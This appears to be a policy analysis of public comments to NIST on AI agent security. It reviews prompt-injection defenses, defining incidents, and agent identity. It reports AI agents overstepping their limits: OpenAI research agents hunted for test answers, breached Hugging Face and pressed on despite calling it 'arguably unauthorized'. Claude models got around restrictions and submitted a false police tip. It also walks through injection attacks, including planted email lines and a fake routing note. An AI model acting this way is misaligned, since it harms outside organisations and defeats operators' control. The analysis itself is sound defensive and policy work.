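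It is uncertain how well this success will carry over to agents. Those classifiers look for dangerous content, such as instructions for making a weapon, which they can recognize no matter who asks for it, but an injected instruction may ask for something ordinary. In one successful attack on a filter, the attacker claimed in a note that company policy required deleting file 13 after every calendar change. Deleting file 13 would be fine if the user had asked for it, so the filter has to determine whether the request came from the user.

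### Twelve defenses under attack

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) was the strongest evidence available to commenters in March. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defenses, most of which had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero.

Those low rates mostly came from tests with a fixed list of known attacks, or with general-purpose attack programs that nobody had adjusted to the defense. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks, which ran in a loop:

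1. A program proposed several hostile texts.
2. It tried each one on the defended model and scored the result.
3. It kept the most promising texts.
4. It used them to write the next batch.

One version of the attack used the model's internal values to calculate promising changes, another trained a language model to write better attacks, and a third had a language model rewrite the best attacks so far. The researchers also held an online competition in which more than 500 people tried to break the defenses by hand.

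| Defense | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Wording that reminds the model of its real task | Above 95% |
| RPO | Wording that a program has tuned against known attacks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Training | 100% |
| StruQ | Training | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filters | Above 90% |
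| PIGuard | Filter | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text distracts a model from a secret task | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defense |

Attacks from the fixed list had beaten MetaSecAlign only 2 percent of the time. Combining several filters did not stop the adaptive attacks either. On a selected set of tasks, human attackers collectively succeeded every time, while the automated search succeeded 69 percent of the time.

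The researchers gave themselves advantages that many attackers lack, including plenty of computing power and, for the filters, the confidence score after each attempt. An attacker who hides an instruction on a web page normally can't see that score, but can practice on a copy of the filter if it is public. Two of the defenses, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are mainly meant to stop jailbreaks. The results still weaken the Forum's case because PromptGuard, its own example of a filter, failed more than 90 percent of the time.

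Commenters drew different conclusions from this research. According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, the Foundation for American Innovation and CSET cite attack success rates above 90 percent, and the filings reject "the model will refuse" as a control. Hayum and colleagues cite the same study as a reason to train and test models against adaptive attackers. The study supports the first conclusion more directly because it shows that the defenses available at the time could not be trusted alone, but it leaves open whether better training could work. Nasr and colleagues themselves still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks.

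### Fixing the plan in advance

Developers can also limit what hostile text can change, accepting that it will sometimes fool the model. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) proposes that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text should not be able to trigger a harmful action. The paper describes six designs that follow this principle, and all of them give up some flexibility.

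In the simplest design, the model picks an action from a fixed list and never sees the result. A customer service agent could send a customer a link to their last order this way, but it could not read the order and answer questions about it. Another design gives each document to a separate model that can only return a limited answer. If an agent is collecting invoices, each model answers yes or no to whether its file is an invoice. Hostile instructions in a file can cause that file to be wrongly included, but they cannot make the agent send other files.

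Plan-then-execute is more flexible. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) describes a planner that writes out all the steps before the agent reads anything from outside. An executor then carries out each step with access only to the tools that step needs. For example, it cannot send email while it is adding up a bill.

The hijacked email reply that Hayum and colleagues describe shows where this design fails. The user wants to tell Bob that she will be at a meeting, and the planner writes three steps:

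1. Read Bob's email.
2. Write a reply that says "I'll be at the meeting".
3. Send the reply to Bob.

A hidden line in Bob's email asks for the reply and the user's calendar to go to an attacker.

The fixed plan stops part of this attack. No step reads the calendar, and the hidden line cannot add one, so the calendar stays private. But the executor still has to find Bob's address in the email, and the hidden line causes it to return the attacker's address instead. The agent then follows its plan and sends the reply to that address.

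The attacker learns only that the user is going to a meeting, but a reply with a contract attached would do much more harm. A developer could prevent this mistake by having ordinary code copy the sender's address from the email's header. That would not help if Bob had asked the user to write to a colleague whose address appeared only in his message.

### Tracking where data came from

CaMeL, the two-model design that Perplexity's filing describes, comes from Google DeepMind and others. It also fixes the steps in advance, but it checks the data as well. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain the mechanism, which would handle Bob's email as follows:

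1. A privileged model, which sees only the user's request, writes a program that refers to the reply address by a name, such as "address".
2. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads Bob's email and looks for the address. The hidden line fools it, and it returns the attacker's address.
3. Ordinary code stores that address with a tag that records its source and who may read it.
4. Before the email goes out, the code checks the tool, the address and the tag against a policy. The policy allows an address taken from an email only if it is in the user's contacts or belongs to her organization. The attacker's address is neither, so the code blocks the email.

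The attack still works on a model, but that model cannot send anything, and no wording in the email can make the code skip its check. But an attacker who took over a colleague's account would still pass the check, because the colleague's address is in the user's contacts.

CaMeL checks each action just before it happens, so an agent may do a lot of work before CaMeL stops it. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole program before any of it runs. For example, a company may require approval before an agent cuts a computer off from the network. If the program has a path that skips the approval, the software rejects the program and reports that path to the model to fix. This early check can't cover information that is unknown until the program runs, such as the address in an unread email, so CaMeL's later checks are still necessary.

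### Why summaries remain exposed

Suppose the user asks for a summary of Bob's email instead of a reply, and the hidden line now tells the agent to write that Bob has moved the meeting to Friday. The agent follows the plan, which is to read the email, summarize it and show the summary to the user. The user goes to the meeting on the wrong day because the summary includes the false claim.

CaMeL can tag the summary as coming from an untrusted email, but the user asked for that summary, and a policy that blocked it would block every summary. Code can't check whether a paragraph is true in the way it can check whether an address is on a list of contacts.

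Hayum and colleagues recommend human review in such cases. But a reviewer who sees only the summary has no reason to doubt that the meeting is on Friday, and reading the whole email to check would make the summary unnecessary. Training and filters, though imperfect, are therefore the main automatic protection for free text. A defense that relied on code alone would leave such text unprotected, which is the best argument for the Forum's position.

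### What CaMeL costs

An agent that blocks every attack may also fail to do much of its work. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, tested CaMeL on 16 banking tasks, three times each. With its policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed only 18 of the 48 runs, about half as many as without them. Some of the tasks require the agent to act on untrusted data, such as by paying a bill described in a file, and the policies forbid that.

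A larger comparison in *SecureClaw* (2026) gave a similar result. None of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw, the system the paper introduces, completed 59.

Both comparisons come from researchers with competing systems, and the SecureClaw team had to adapt CaMeL's code to its own setup. Still, two separate groups found that CaMeL completed well under half of the tasks. Its perfect security scores also warrant some caution, because both groups used a standard set of attacks rather than attacks that kept adapting to CaMeL. Five of the researchers who broke the 12 earlier defenses also helped design CaMeL, and their study of those defenses did not include CaMeL.

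Garby and colleagues recovered much of the lost work by letting the agent's program explicitly approve some untrusted values. Their agent completed about twice as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policies on, and only two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both cases, the user had asked the agent to follow the payment instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. An agent cannot follow a file's instructions while also ignoring them, which is the same difficulty as with summaries.

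They also found a gap in CaMeL's tracking. Suppose a program marks every bank customer as rich and then removes the mark from those with low balances. The code never touches the mark of a customer with a high balance, so CaMeL does not treat it as private, even though it now shows that the balance is high. The program could leak that information in an email. An attacker can't write the program, though, and would have to find one that happens to work this way.

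A more practical weakness appears when agents work together. For *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system in which a coordinating agent, a database agent and a messaging agent each used CaMeL. The user asked the system to summarize job applicants and send the summary to Julie on Slack, but the database contained a hidden instruction to email the data to an outsider. The coordinating agent correctly treated the summary as untrusted, then pasted it into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent trusted the whole request as if its own user had written it, and emailed the data to the outsider.

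Their solution is to send instructions and data between agents separately. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 percent of the time with CaMeL in each agent, and never with the separate channels. Agents also completed fewer tasks with the separate channels, but the drop was modest for the strongest of the five models tested. If this trend continues, designs like CaMeL will become more practical as models improve.

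CaMeL can also use more computing power. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that a version for agents that operate a computer through its screen added 1.88 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) as an undefended agent uses. Attackers could still mislead these agents by making an advertisement look like a cookie notice.

### How often injections succeed now

The newest models resist injection much better in some settings than in others. VentureBeat reported results for Claude Opus 4.6 that Anthropic published a month before NIST's deadline. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 injection attempts failed. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6 percent after 200 attempts.

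Anthropic's extra safeguards reduced that last figure to 57.1 percent. They stopped about a quarter of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, which is useful but not enough for a primary control.

Later models have done better on coding. The table's figures for Opus 4.8 and the June models come from Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that took them from Anthropic's system card, the report a developer publishes with a new model.

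| Claude model | Setting | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding, 200 attempts | 0% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, one attempt | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, 200 attempts | 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards |
| Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 2.09% |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 0.41% |

The coding results for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 come from different reports and probably different tests, so they don't show that the later model was weaker. The fall from 2.09 to 0.41 percent is more informative because both figures come from the June report.

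Even 0.41 percent may be too high if an attacker can keep trying. If that is the success rate per attempt and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts is 1 − 0.9959^200, or about 56 percent. The real chance is probably lower, because attempts are not independent. Attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8 percent of the time per attempt. If those attempts had been independent, at least one in 200 would almost certainly have succeeded, but the actual rate of at least one success was 78.6 percent. Attacks seem to fail every time on some tasks and succeed easily on others.

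Outside benchmarks also show progress. Anthropic reported in June that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an injection benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. The system card for Mythos 5.1 describes it as Anthropic's most robust model so far on an external test of indirect injection. However, these figures all concern one company's models and are little evidence about models from OpenAI or Google.

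In a test by the security company Reco, an attack still worked on a recent model, Fable 5. Reco connected the model to a customer records system and told it never to follow instructions inside the records. Reco then planted a false "routing note" in one record, with a request to look up a different company's deals. The model did so, and its stated reason was to avoid interfering with an existing deal. Reco's example does not include a success rate. A simple rule allowing searches only for the company the user had named could have stopped the attack.

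### What would settle the question

The case for relying on the model would become much stronger if skilled human and automated attackers repeatedly failed to hijack a general assistant, despite knowing exactly how its defenses worked and having hundreds of attempts at each task. The tests would also have to include browsing the web and using a graphical interface, since good results on coding have not carried over to other settings. Nasr and colleagues point out that even such tests could not prove a defense secure, only that these attackers had failed to break it.

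The case for enforcing security in code would be much stronger if a design like CaMeL, with realistic policies, completed nearly as many tasks as the same model without protection. Developers would then have little reason to leave a payment or an email address to the model's judgment. Peters-Gill and colleagues have found signs of progress with stronger models, but they left out the policies that kept CaMeL from completing so many banking tasks.

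The evidence so far supports the Future of Life Institute on actions that code can check, such as a payment to a known supplier, and the Forum on dangers that depend on what a text means, because no one has yet written a rule that can tell a false summary from a true one.

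## Whether harm without an attacker is a security incident

Filters and training against prompt injection are designed for cases where somebody is trying to fool the agent. Anthropic told NIST that the agency's documents have no category for an agent that does harm while staying within its permissions, without having been hacked or misused.

Anthropic found the gap in five NIST publications. The 2025 taxonomy of attacks leaves out failures caused by design flaws, and a draft on misuse leaves out accidents. SP 800-218A, on secure development, stops before deployment. In SP 800-61, on incident response, all seven sample incidents begin with "an attacker". NIST came closest to closing the gap in an April 2024 draft on generative AI, which listed misaligned goals and deceptive behavior as risks, but it dropped them from the final version that July. Anthropic considers each choice reasonable on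 its own, but together they reflect an assumption that harm comes from an outside adversary or from someone deliberately misusing the system.

### Three examples and the federal definition

Anthropic gives three examples:

- **Deleted emails.** A user tells an agent to delete all of last month's emails and everything from one particular person. She means only the emails that meet both conditions, but the agent deletes every email that meets either one.
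- **The calendar invitation.** An agent without email access discovers that it can pass on a message by writing it into the description of a calendar invitation.
- **Inferred salaries.** An agent that may not use the human resources (HR) system works out what employees earn from budget documents, public information and offer letters in shared storage.

Under federal law, an event is a cybersecurity incident if it endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a system "without lawful authority". Anthropic argues that its examples fail both parts of this test. Users had given the agents the access they used, so the agents arguably had authority, and the harm often comes from what an agent does in the world rather than from what happens to data.

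But the definition has a second half, which Anthropic's filing does not discuss. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) quotes the full definition, under which an event also counts if it violates, or imminently threatens to violate, the law, security policies or procedures, or acceptable use policies. An event therefore qualifies if the answer is yes in both middle columns below, or in the last column.

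| Example | Did the agent lack authority? | Did it endanger confidentiality, integrity or availability? | Did it break a law or policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted emails | Probably not, since the user asked it to delete emails | Yes, the emails are gone | Only if the company requires staff to keep them |
| Calendar invitation | Probably not, since it was allowed to edit the calendar | Hardly, unless the message was secret | Yes, if the company withheld email to stop it from contacting people |
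| Inferred salaries | Not for any single document | Arguably, since the salaries are no longer secret | Yes, if company policy restricts pay data as well as the HR system |

Deleting the emails damages data more than Anthropic's argument suggests. Suppose 400 emails arrived last month, 300 came from the person in question over several years, and 20 are in both groups. The agent deletes 680 emails instead of 20. That is a loss of availability, so only the question of authority keeps it outside the first half of the definition. Anthropic says its examples are not user errors, but this user, read literally, asked for what the agent did. A careful assistant would have asked her what she meant.

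Anthropic says the salary example involves no technical breach of confidentiality, because the agent was allowed to read every document it used. That reading is narrow, because a company that locks its HR system wants to protect the salaries, and database designers have worried for decades about people piecing together secrets from records they are allowed to read.

A company could therefore bring the calendar and salary examples under the existing definition by writing suitable policies. Anthropic's point about detection is harder to answer. SP 800-61 tells defenders to look for unauthorized access, stolen credentials and unusual network traffic, but the three agents might not produce any of these signs. A policy against contacting people through the calendar also helps only if someone anticipates that an agent could use it that way.

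Microsoft shares Anthropic's concern and wants NIST to update its definition of an incident. Anthropic wants a shared vocabulary that lets developers and their customers describe such failures precisely enough to compare and measure them. It isn't asking for a test that classifies every case.

### The agent as an insider

Security teams already know the threat of employees who abuse legitimate access. The Future of Life Institute told NIST that advanced agents should be distrusted by default, partly because an agent could become a "synthetic insider threat".

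The institute describes an insider agent that pursues its own aims, whereas Anthropic's agents try to do what the user asked but take a route she would not have approved. Each of the insider's actions may be permitted, even as it collects more data and access over months than any of its tasks require. Colleagues may notice when an employee starts behaving strangely, but an agent has no social life for them to observe. The institute recommends treating this accumulation as a warning sign and testing agents over long periods as well as in short sessions.

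It also claims that such an agent would be "entirely invisible" to conventional detection. This is an overstatement, since a company can check whether an agent copies more files than its job requires, as it does with employees. The institute's own warning sign relies on that kind of monitoring.

The institute is more persuasive about authority. It points out that existing frameworks don't establish how to resolve conflicts among an agent's user, its developer, the platform it runs on and other agents. Until that is settled, the phrase "without lawful authority" is hard to apply. For example, an employee who asks an agent what her colleagues earn has authorized the search, but her employer has not.

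### Safety and security

Few commenters seem to have argued openly against a wider view of security. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market research group that one might expect to oppose this view, wrote that AI safety and AI security are "inextricably linked". It praised NIST for looking beyond traditional cybersecurity and described AI security as a spectrum from ordinary software fixes to safeguards on behavior.

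The definition of a security incident can affect what information competitors may share without antitrust risk. In 2014, US antitrust agencies assured competitors that sharing information about cyber threats would rarely cause antitrust problems. They described such information mainly as technical signs of an attack, such as malicious web addresses. The Competitive Enterprise Institute wants to add patterns of prompt injection and signs of poisoned training data. Both additions concern attacks, so neither would clearly cover two rival companies that share information about agents sending messages through calendars with no attacker involved. The group also requests a broader antitrust safe harbor for work on AI safety and security, which might cover that exchange.

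The best case for keeping security and safety apart comes from outside the docket. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) drew on 23 experts to work out what a report on an attacked agent should contain. It distinguishes security, which protects an AI system from malicious outsiders, from safety, which protects outsiders from the AI system. A security report needs more information about the attacker than a safety report does. For example, Pustozerova and colleagues want it to record what entered the agent's memory and which other agents it trusted, so that investigators can find tampering and trace where a breach began.

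Much of that information would be useless for the deleted emails. The remedies also differ. A security team removes an intruder and replaces stolen passwords, while the email user needs her messages back and an agent that asks better questions. A wider definition could also give the team too many reports to sort through. If each of a company's 5,000 employees has an agent that misreads one request a month, the team gets 5,000 reports a month and has to find a handful of real break-ins among them.

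Investigators often can't tell at the start whether there is an attacker. An agent that sends out a confidential file may have misunderstood its task or obeyed an attacker's hidden instruction. The company has to stop the agent and save the logs in either case, so having separate teams and procedures for the two cases could lose time.

The Box Commons wants its separate domain for behavioral safety to have its own profile alongside the AI Risk Management Framework. Infrastructure testers would ask whether an attacker can get in, and behavior testers would ask whether the system does harm when it works as designed. Outside assessors would then check both. The Box Commons expects insurers to enforce the result, because they could make coverage depend on it. It reports that new standard exclusions for generative AI took effect in January 2026 and estimates that about 95 percent of insurers are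 adopting them.

The evidence The Box Commons cites is more relevant to its proposal than to agents. The two court cases and several of the state laws concern chatbots that harmed or might harm vulnerable users, and NIST had excluded chatbots from the request except where they bear on agent security. Most of the categories in the proposed profile, such as recognizing a user in crisis, have little to do with a calendar invitation. But The Box Commons does raise an awkward possibility for developers. Anthropic describes its examples as failures in which nothing malfunctioned, but a court that treats an AI system as a product might call the same behavior a design defect.

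### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face sent NIST a comment in March and found an intruder in its systems in July. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face blamed an autonomous AI agent system but did not know which model powered it. Investigators later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events.

On July 21, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models were responsible. OpenAI had been testing their hacking ability internally, with their usual safeguards reduced, in an environment meant to keep them off the open internet. Hugging Face had detected and stopped the activity before the two companies' teams spoke.

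The fullest account is OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (August 2026). A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage. Its agents reached the internet, ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, took full control of one and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's own research network.

The agents were looking for the answers to their test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another came from those 198. Most agents already had the answer they needed but wrongly believed that the grading software would require more, and the intrusion did not improve their scores.

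No person directed the agents to attack Hugging Face. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the activity was "arguably unauthorized" and possibly risky, then returned to the goal. A second agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems until another agent told it to proceed and gave it a six-minute deadline.

The breach was a cybersecurity incident for Hugging Face under the existing definition, which does not require a human attacker. The agents had no authority to enter the company's systems, and they took private data. The breach is poor evidence for the gap Anthropic described because these agents went far outside their permissions.

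The OpenAI incident is better evidence that ordinary incident response can miss the cause. OpenAI opened a security incident on July 5, after the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. Its team closed a known weakness, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, and the tests resumed. Closing the weakness had not changed what the agents were trying to do, and by July 8 they were online and exchanging messages again. Within days they were inside Hugging Face's systems.

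A better definition might not have prevented this, since poor communication inside OpenAI explains the failure at least as well as a missing category does. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled the July incident did not know about the message exchange or understand its importance.

The agents also only partly fit the Future of Life Institute's description of an insider. They worked inside OpenAI's network for weeks before anyone understood what was happening, but they were not very discreet, since they caused an outage during that time.

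### Anthropic's own cases

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during hacking tests. The instructions said Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. The earliest case occurred in January 2026, two months before Anthropic's filing, and the company found it only after disclosing the other three in July. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

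Misleading instructions explain some of this behavior, but probably not all of it. When Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions. Anthropic calls the behavior misaligned but notes that the models pursued nothing beyond the exercise and sometimes tried to stop the task. It thinks such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use.

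In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 took actions beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organizations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the testers had deliberately enabled internet access. A mistaken connection therefore cannot account for those runs.

The cases that came out on October 9 were milder and closer to the three examples in the filing. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups them into four kinds:

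- Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website.
- It got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee.
- It evaded limits in its own tool for fetching web pages.

Federal, state or local agencies ran some of the websites. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. It says the cases had minimal real-world impact and were significantly less severe than the earlier break-ins.

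Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On July 18 it reached a page about an unsolved homicide and sent a tip to the Philadelphia police through a sensitive form.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of Claude's instructions, which prohibited logging in, making purchases, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". Claude wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. The police system flagged the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

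This case supports Anthropic's argument better than the Hugging Face breach does. Nobody had hacked the agent, the form was open to the public, and no explicit instruction prohibited using it. The agent could also have caused harm outside the test, since detectives could have spent time on an invented witness. But the people who designed the test share the blame, because they sent an agent to random live websites and left it to decide what to do there.

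### What counts as a control incident

Later in October, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices that define a "control incident" as one or more agents taking "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These limits may be explicit or implicit, but they must serve to define the agent's task or keep it under human oversight.

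"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. If an attacker hides a line on a shop's page that makes a purchasing agent overpay, the purchase counts as instructed because the attacker directed it.

The agencies distinguish control incidents, in which the AI system is the source of the trouble, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a system or its information is the target. One event can be both. A control incident can also happen outside computer security, for example when an agent makes an unauthorized payment or contacts outsiders without permission.

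The table applies both definitions to the cases so far.

| Case | Cybersecurity incident? | Control incident? |
|---|---|---|
| Shop page hijacks a purchasing agent | Yes | No, an attacker gave the instruction |
| Hugging Face breach | Yes | Yes |
| False police tip | Doubtful | Probably, if it was significant |
| Calendar invitation | Only if it broke a law or policy | Yes, if the lack of email access was a deliberate limit and the message was significant |
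| Inferred salaries | Arguable | Probably, if nobody asked for the salaries |
| Deleted emails | Probably not | Probably not |

The new term fills much of the gap. Because implicit limits count, a company can call the calendar trick an incident even if it did not foresee it. The agencies also give the two kinds of incident separate names but build on the same NIST guidance for both, including SP 800-61. This answers much of the worry about blurring them, since a security team can use its existing procedures without assuming that every case has an attacker.

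The definition is hard to apply to the salary example. If an employee asked for her colleagues' pay, the classification depends on whether she or her employer counts as the operator. "Significant" is also open to interpretation. NIST, NSA and CISA advise organizations to set their own severity criteria and leave a common scoring system to future work. Until one exists, two companies could classify the same false tip differently, making their figures hard to compare whether or not reporting becomes compulsory.

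The agencies wrote the practices primarily for organizations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. They say only that the practices "may also apply" to organizations that deploy such agents, so most companies that use agents are not the main audience. All three of Anthropic's examples involve ordinary office work.

The most natural reading of both definitions still excludes the deleted emails. The user told the agent to delete emails, and the agent broke no control when it misread her. It arguably exceeded the implicit scope of the task, but by that standard almost any misunderstanding would qualify. Catching the mistake in time would not make it a near-miss either, because the agencies define a near-miss as an event that risked becoming a control incident.

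It is reasonable to leave such mistakes to the people who build and support the software when a user can recover her emails from the trash. Doing so is harder to defend when an agent misreads an equally ambiguous request and deletes a hospital's appointment records. The hospital would need the same urgent response as after an attack, but under the current definitions it might have no incident to report.

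## How agents should identify themselves

To classify an incident, investigators have to know whether a person or an agent caused it. The OpenID Foundation, a nonprofit that maintains widely used login standards, told NIST that many companies can't determine this. Its *Response to NIST Request for Information* calls credential sharing the most pressing threat to agent systems today. People give agents their own passwords, access keys and login sessions, so the agents work under those people's names.

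### Borrowed passwords

According to the filing, agents at insurance companies decide claims while logged in as human adjusters. At private equity firms, assistants search email and shared files with a partner's login.

Suppose an adjuster named Maria gives an agent her password, and the claims system later records that Maria approved an $18,000 claim at 2:14 p.m. The log entry would be the same whether Maria approved the claim herself, the agent misread the insurance policy, or the agent obeyed an instruction that the claimant had hidden in a repair estimate.

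Letting the agent use Maria's account also weakens other controls. Software that looks for stolen accounts compares activity with how each person normally works, which is less reliable now that Maria's account handles forty claims an hour through the night. To stop the agent, the company has to change Maria's password, which locks her out as well.

The foundation cites its members' accounts but gives no count of how many companies do this. Its ranking also differs from that of Wallsten and Oh Lam, who put indirect prompt injection first. The two views are compatible, because prompt injection is itself an attack, while a borrowed password increases the damage an attack can do and hides the cause afterward. Borrowed passwords are also much easier to fix than prompt injection, which is a good reason to start with them.

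Companies share credentials mainly because it is quick. Identity teams told the foundation that they get only days to connect an agent to company systems, so they reuse API keys, long fixed strings that work like passwords for software. Some had little choice, because in March OpenAI and Anthropic still required API keys for direct access to their models. A company that wanted to keep keys away from its agents had to build a gateway to hold them.

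### What a separate identity would do

Software can prove its rights with a token, a piece of data that it presents with each request instead of a password. If Maria's agent had its own identity, the process could go like this:

1. **Issue a credential.** The company registers the agent and gives it its own cryptographic key, so the claims system can distinguish the agent's requests from Maria's.
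2. **Record the delegation.** Maria logs in herself and authorizes the agent to act for her. The agent's token names both of them.
3. **Limit the scope and lifetime.** The token allows the agent to approve claims of up to $2,000 in one system, and it expires after five minutes.
4. **Pass on less.** The agent asks a sub-agent to check photos of a damaged car. It exchanges its token for a narrower one, which lets the sub-agent read those photos and do nothing else.
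5. **Revoke it.** If the agent behaves strangely or Maria leaves the company, an administrator cancels the agent's credential. Maria's account and the company's other agents keep working.

The $18,000 approval would now fail. For a smaller claim, the log would show which agent acted, that it acted for Maria, what she had allowed and when that permission expired. The foundation also wants logs to record who issued each token and how the token's rights narrowed each time an agent passed them on.

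The foundation's filing recommends that tokens for most tasks last only minutes, but its members have seen working systems with tokens that last four months. A longer lifetime gives a thief more time to use a stolen token. Many tokens also work for anyone who holds them. An extension called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP) makes the agent sign each request with a private key, so a stolen token is useless without the key.

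Short token lifetimes offer less protection against an attacker who has hijacked the agent itself, because the agent can request a new token whenever the old one expires. The foundation wants the system to reassess the agent's rights before each renewal, but this helps only if there are already signs of a problem.

Delegation is also harder than these five steps suggest, because a request may pass from a person through several agents, and the last service may receive only the final agent's name. The working group that maintains OAuth, the main standard for giving one program limited access to an account on another, is developing "transaction tokens" that would carry a record of the whole chain. Few systems used them when the foundation filed its response.

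OAuth also assumes that one person grants access, while an agent in a group chat may serve twelve people. Suppose eleven are allowed to read payroll files and one isn't. If the agent gets only the permissions all twelve share, it can't help the eleven with payroll. If it gets every permission any of them has, the twelfth can read the payroll files by asking the agent. The foundation says current frameworks have no way to express this choice.

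It is not settled what an agent's identity belongs to. The foundation distinguishes the agent's code, the running copy, the instructions and context that shape its behavior, whoever holds the credential, and the person the agent acts for. An update could change the first three without changing the credential, and there is no agreement on whether the result is the same agent.

### Five designs

*NIST and AI agents* (DePriest, Wang and Malnick, 2026) describes agent identity as several problems rather than one. The designs that commenters proposed fit this description, since each starts from a different problem. DePriest, Wang and Malnick work for the password company 1Password, which also advised NIST.

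**Okta** wants agents to have "first-class digital identities", which in practice means an entry in the company directory, like an employee's. Its product for this went on general sale on April 30, about seven weeks after NIST's deadline. According to the news site Forkast, the product finds unregistered agents, assigns each one a human owner and controls access through a central gateway. This would solve Maria's problem, but a directory inside one insurance company does little for a garage that receives a message from the insurer's agent.

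**GoDaddy** would tie an agent's name to an internet domain, so the garage could check that the agent belongs to whoever controls the insurer's web address. Every company already uses this naming system, but its main weakness would remain. A criminal can register an address that differs from the insurer's by one letter and get a valid name for a fraudulent agent.

**Cloudflare**, which protects websites and delivers their pages, favors cryptographic proof. The agent signs its requests with a private key, and the website checks the signature with the matching public key. This is a large improvement on the line of text that browsers and bots use to identify themselves today, which anyone can copy. However, a signature identifies only the holder of a key. It doesn't show whether that holder is trustworthy or which person sent the agent.

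The OpenID Foundation would build on OAuth, on its own login standard, OpenID Connect, and on SPIFFE, which gives running programs short-lived identities without a stored password. These standards work well when both sides already know which issuers to trust. For strangers, the foundation proposes a "trust fabric". If an insurer's agent contacts a garage that doesn't know the insurer, an organization that both companies trust signs a statement about the insurer, and the insurer signs one about its agent. The garage's software checks the signatures back to that organization and refuses the connection if any of them fails.

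The OpenID Foundation's *OIDF responds to NIST on AI agent security* (2026) argues that the most urgent risks are failures of trust rather than technology. It cites cable modems as evidence that signature checks can work at a large enough scale. Hundreds of millions of modems and similar devices check that their software carries a valid signature before running it. This is good evidence about scale but weaker evidence about agents, because a modem runs the same approved software until the next update, while an agent's behavior can change with the next page it reads.

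**CNAS** would add a signed attestation of the agent's developer, model and harness. This is the only design that would give the other side much information about how the agent works. The garage could refuse agents with a known flaw, for example. But two agents with the same model and harness can behave very differently if their owners give them different instructions. An attacker could also use the attestation to learn which known tricks to try.

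| Design | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Okta's directory | Which of the company's agents acted, and who is responsible for it | Whether outsiders should trust the agent |
| GoDaddy's domain names | Who controls the address behind the agent | Whether that owner is honest |
| Cloudflare's signatures | That the request came from the holder of a particular key | Who sent the agent, and why |
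| OpenID's standards | Who delegated which rights, and who vouches for the issuer | Whether the agent is using those rights as the person intended |
| CNAS's attestation | Who built the agent, and from what | What its owner told it to do |

A company could combine all five and still not know whether somebody has hijacked the agent. A hidden instruction changes what the agent does with its key without changing the key, the owner, the model or the harness, so every signature would still be valid.

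An agent's identity still helps after a hijacking, because signed records link each action to a responsible party, as the digital identity company SpruceID argues. In Maria's case, investigators can use the log to find the agent and the repair estimate it had just read.

The foundation also wants to tie every agent to a person or company, so that someone is liable for losses. It suggests learning from payment card networks, which have established rules on liability.

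### The dispute over the open web

Inside a company, one employer sets the rules for both the agent and the system it uses, but on the open web, the people running the agent and those running the system may want opposite things.

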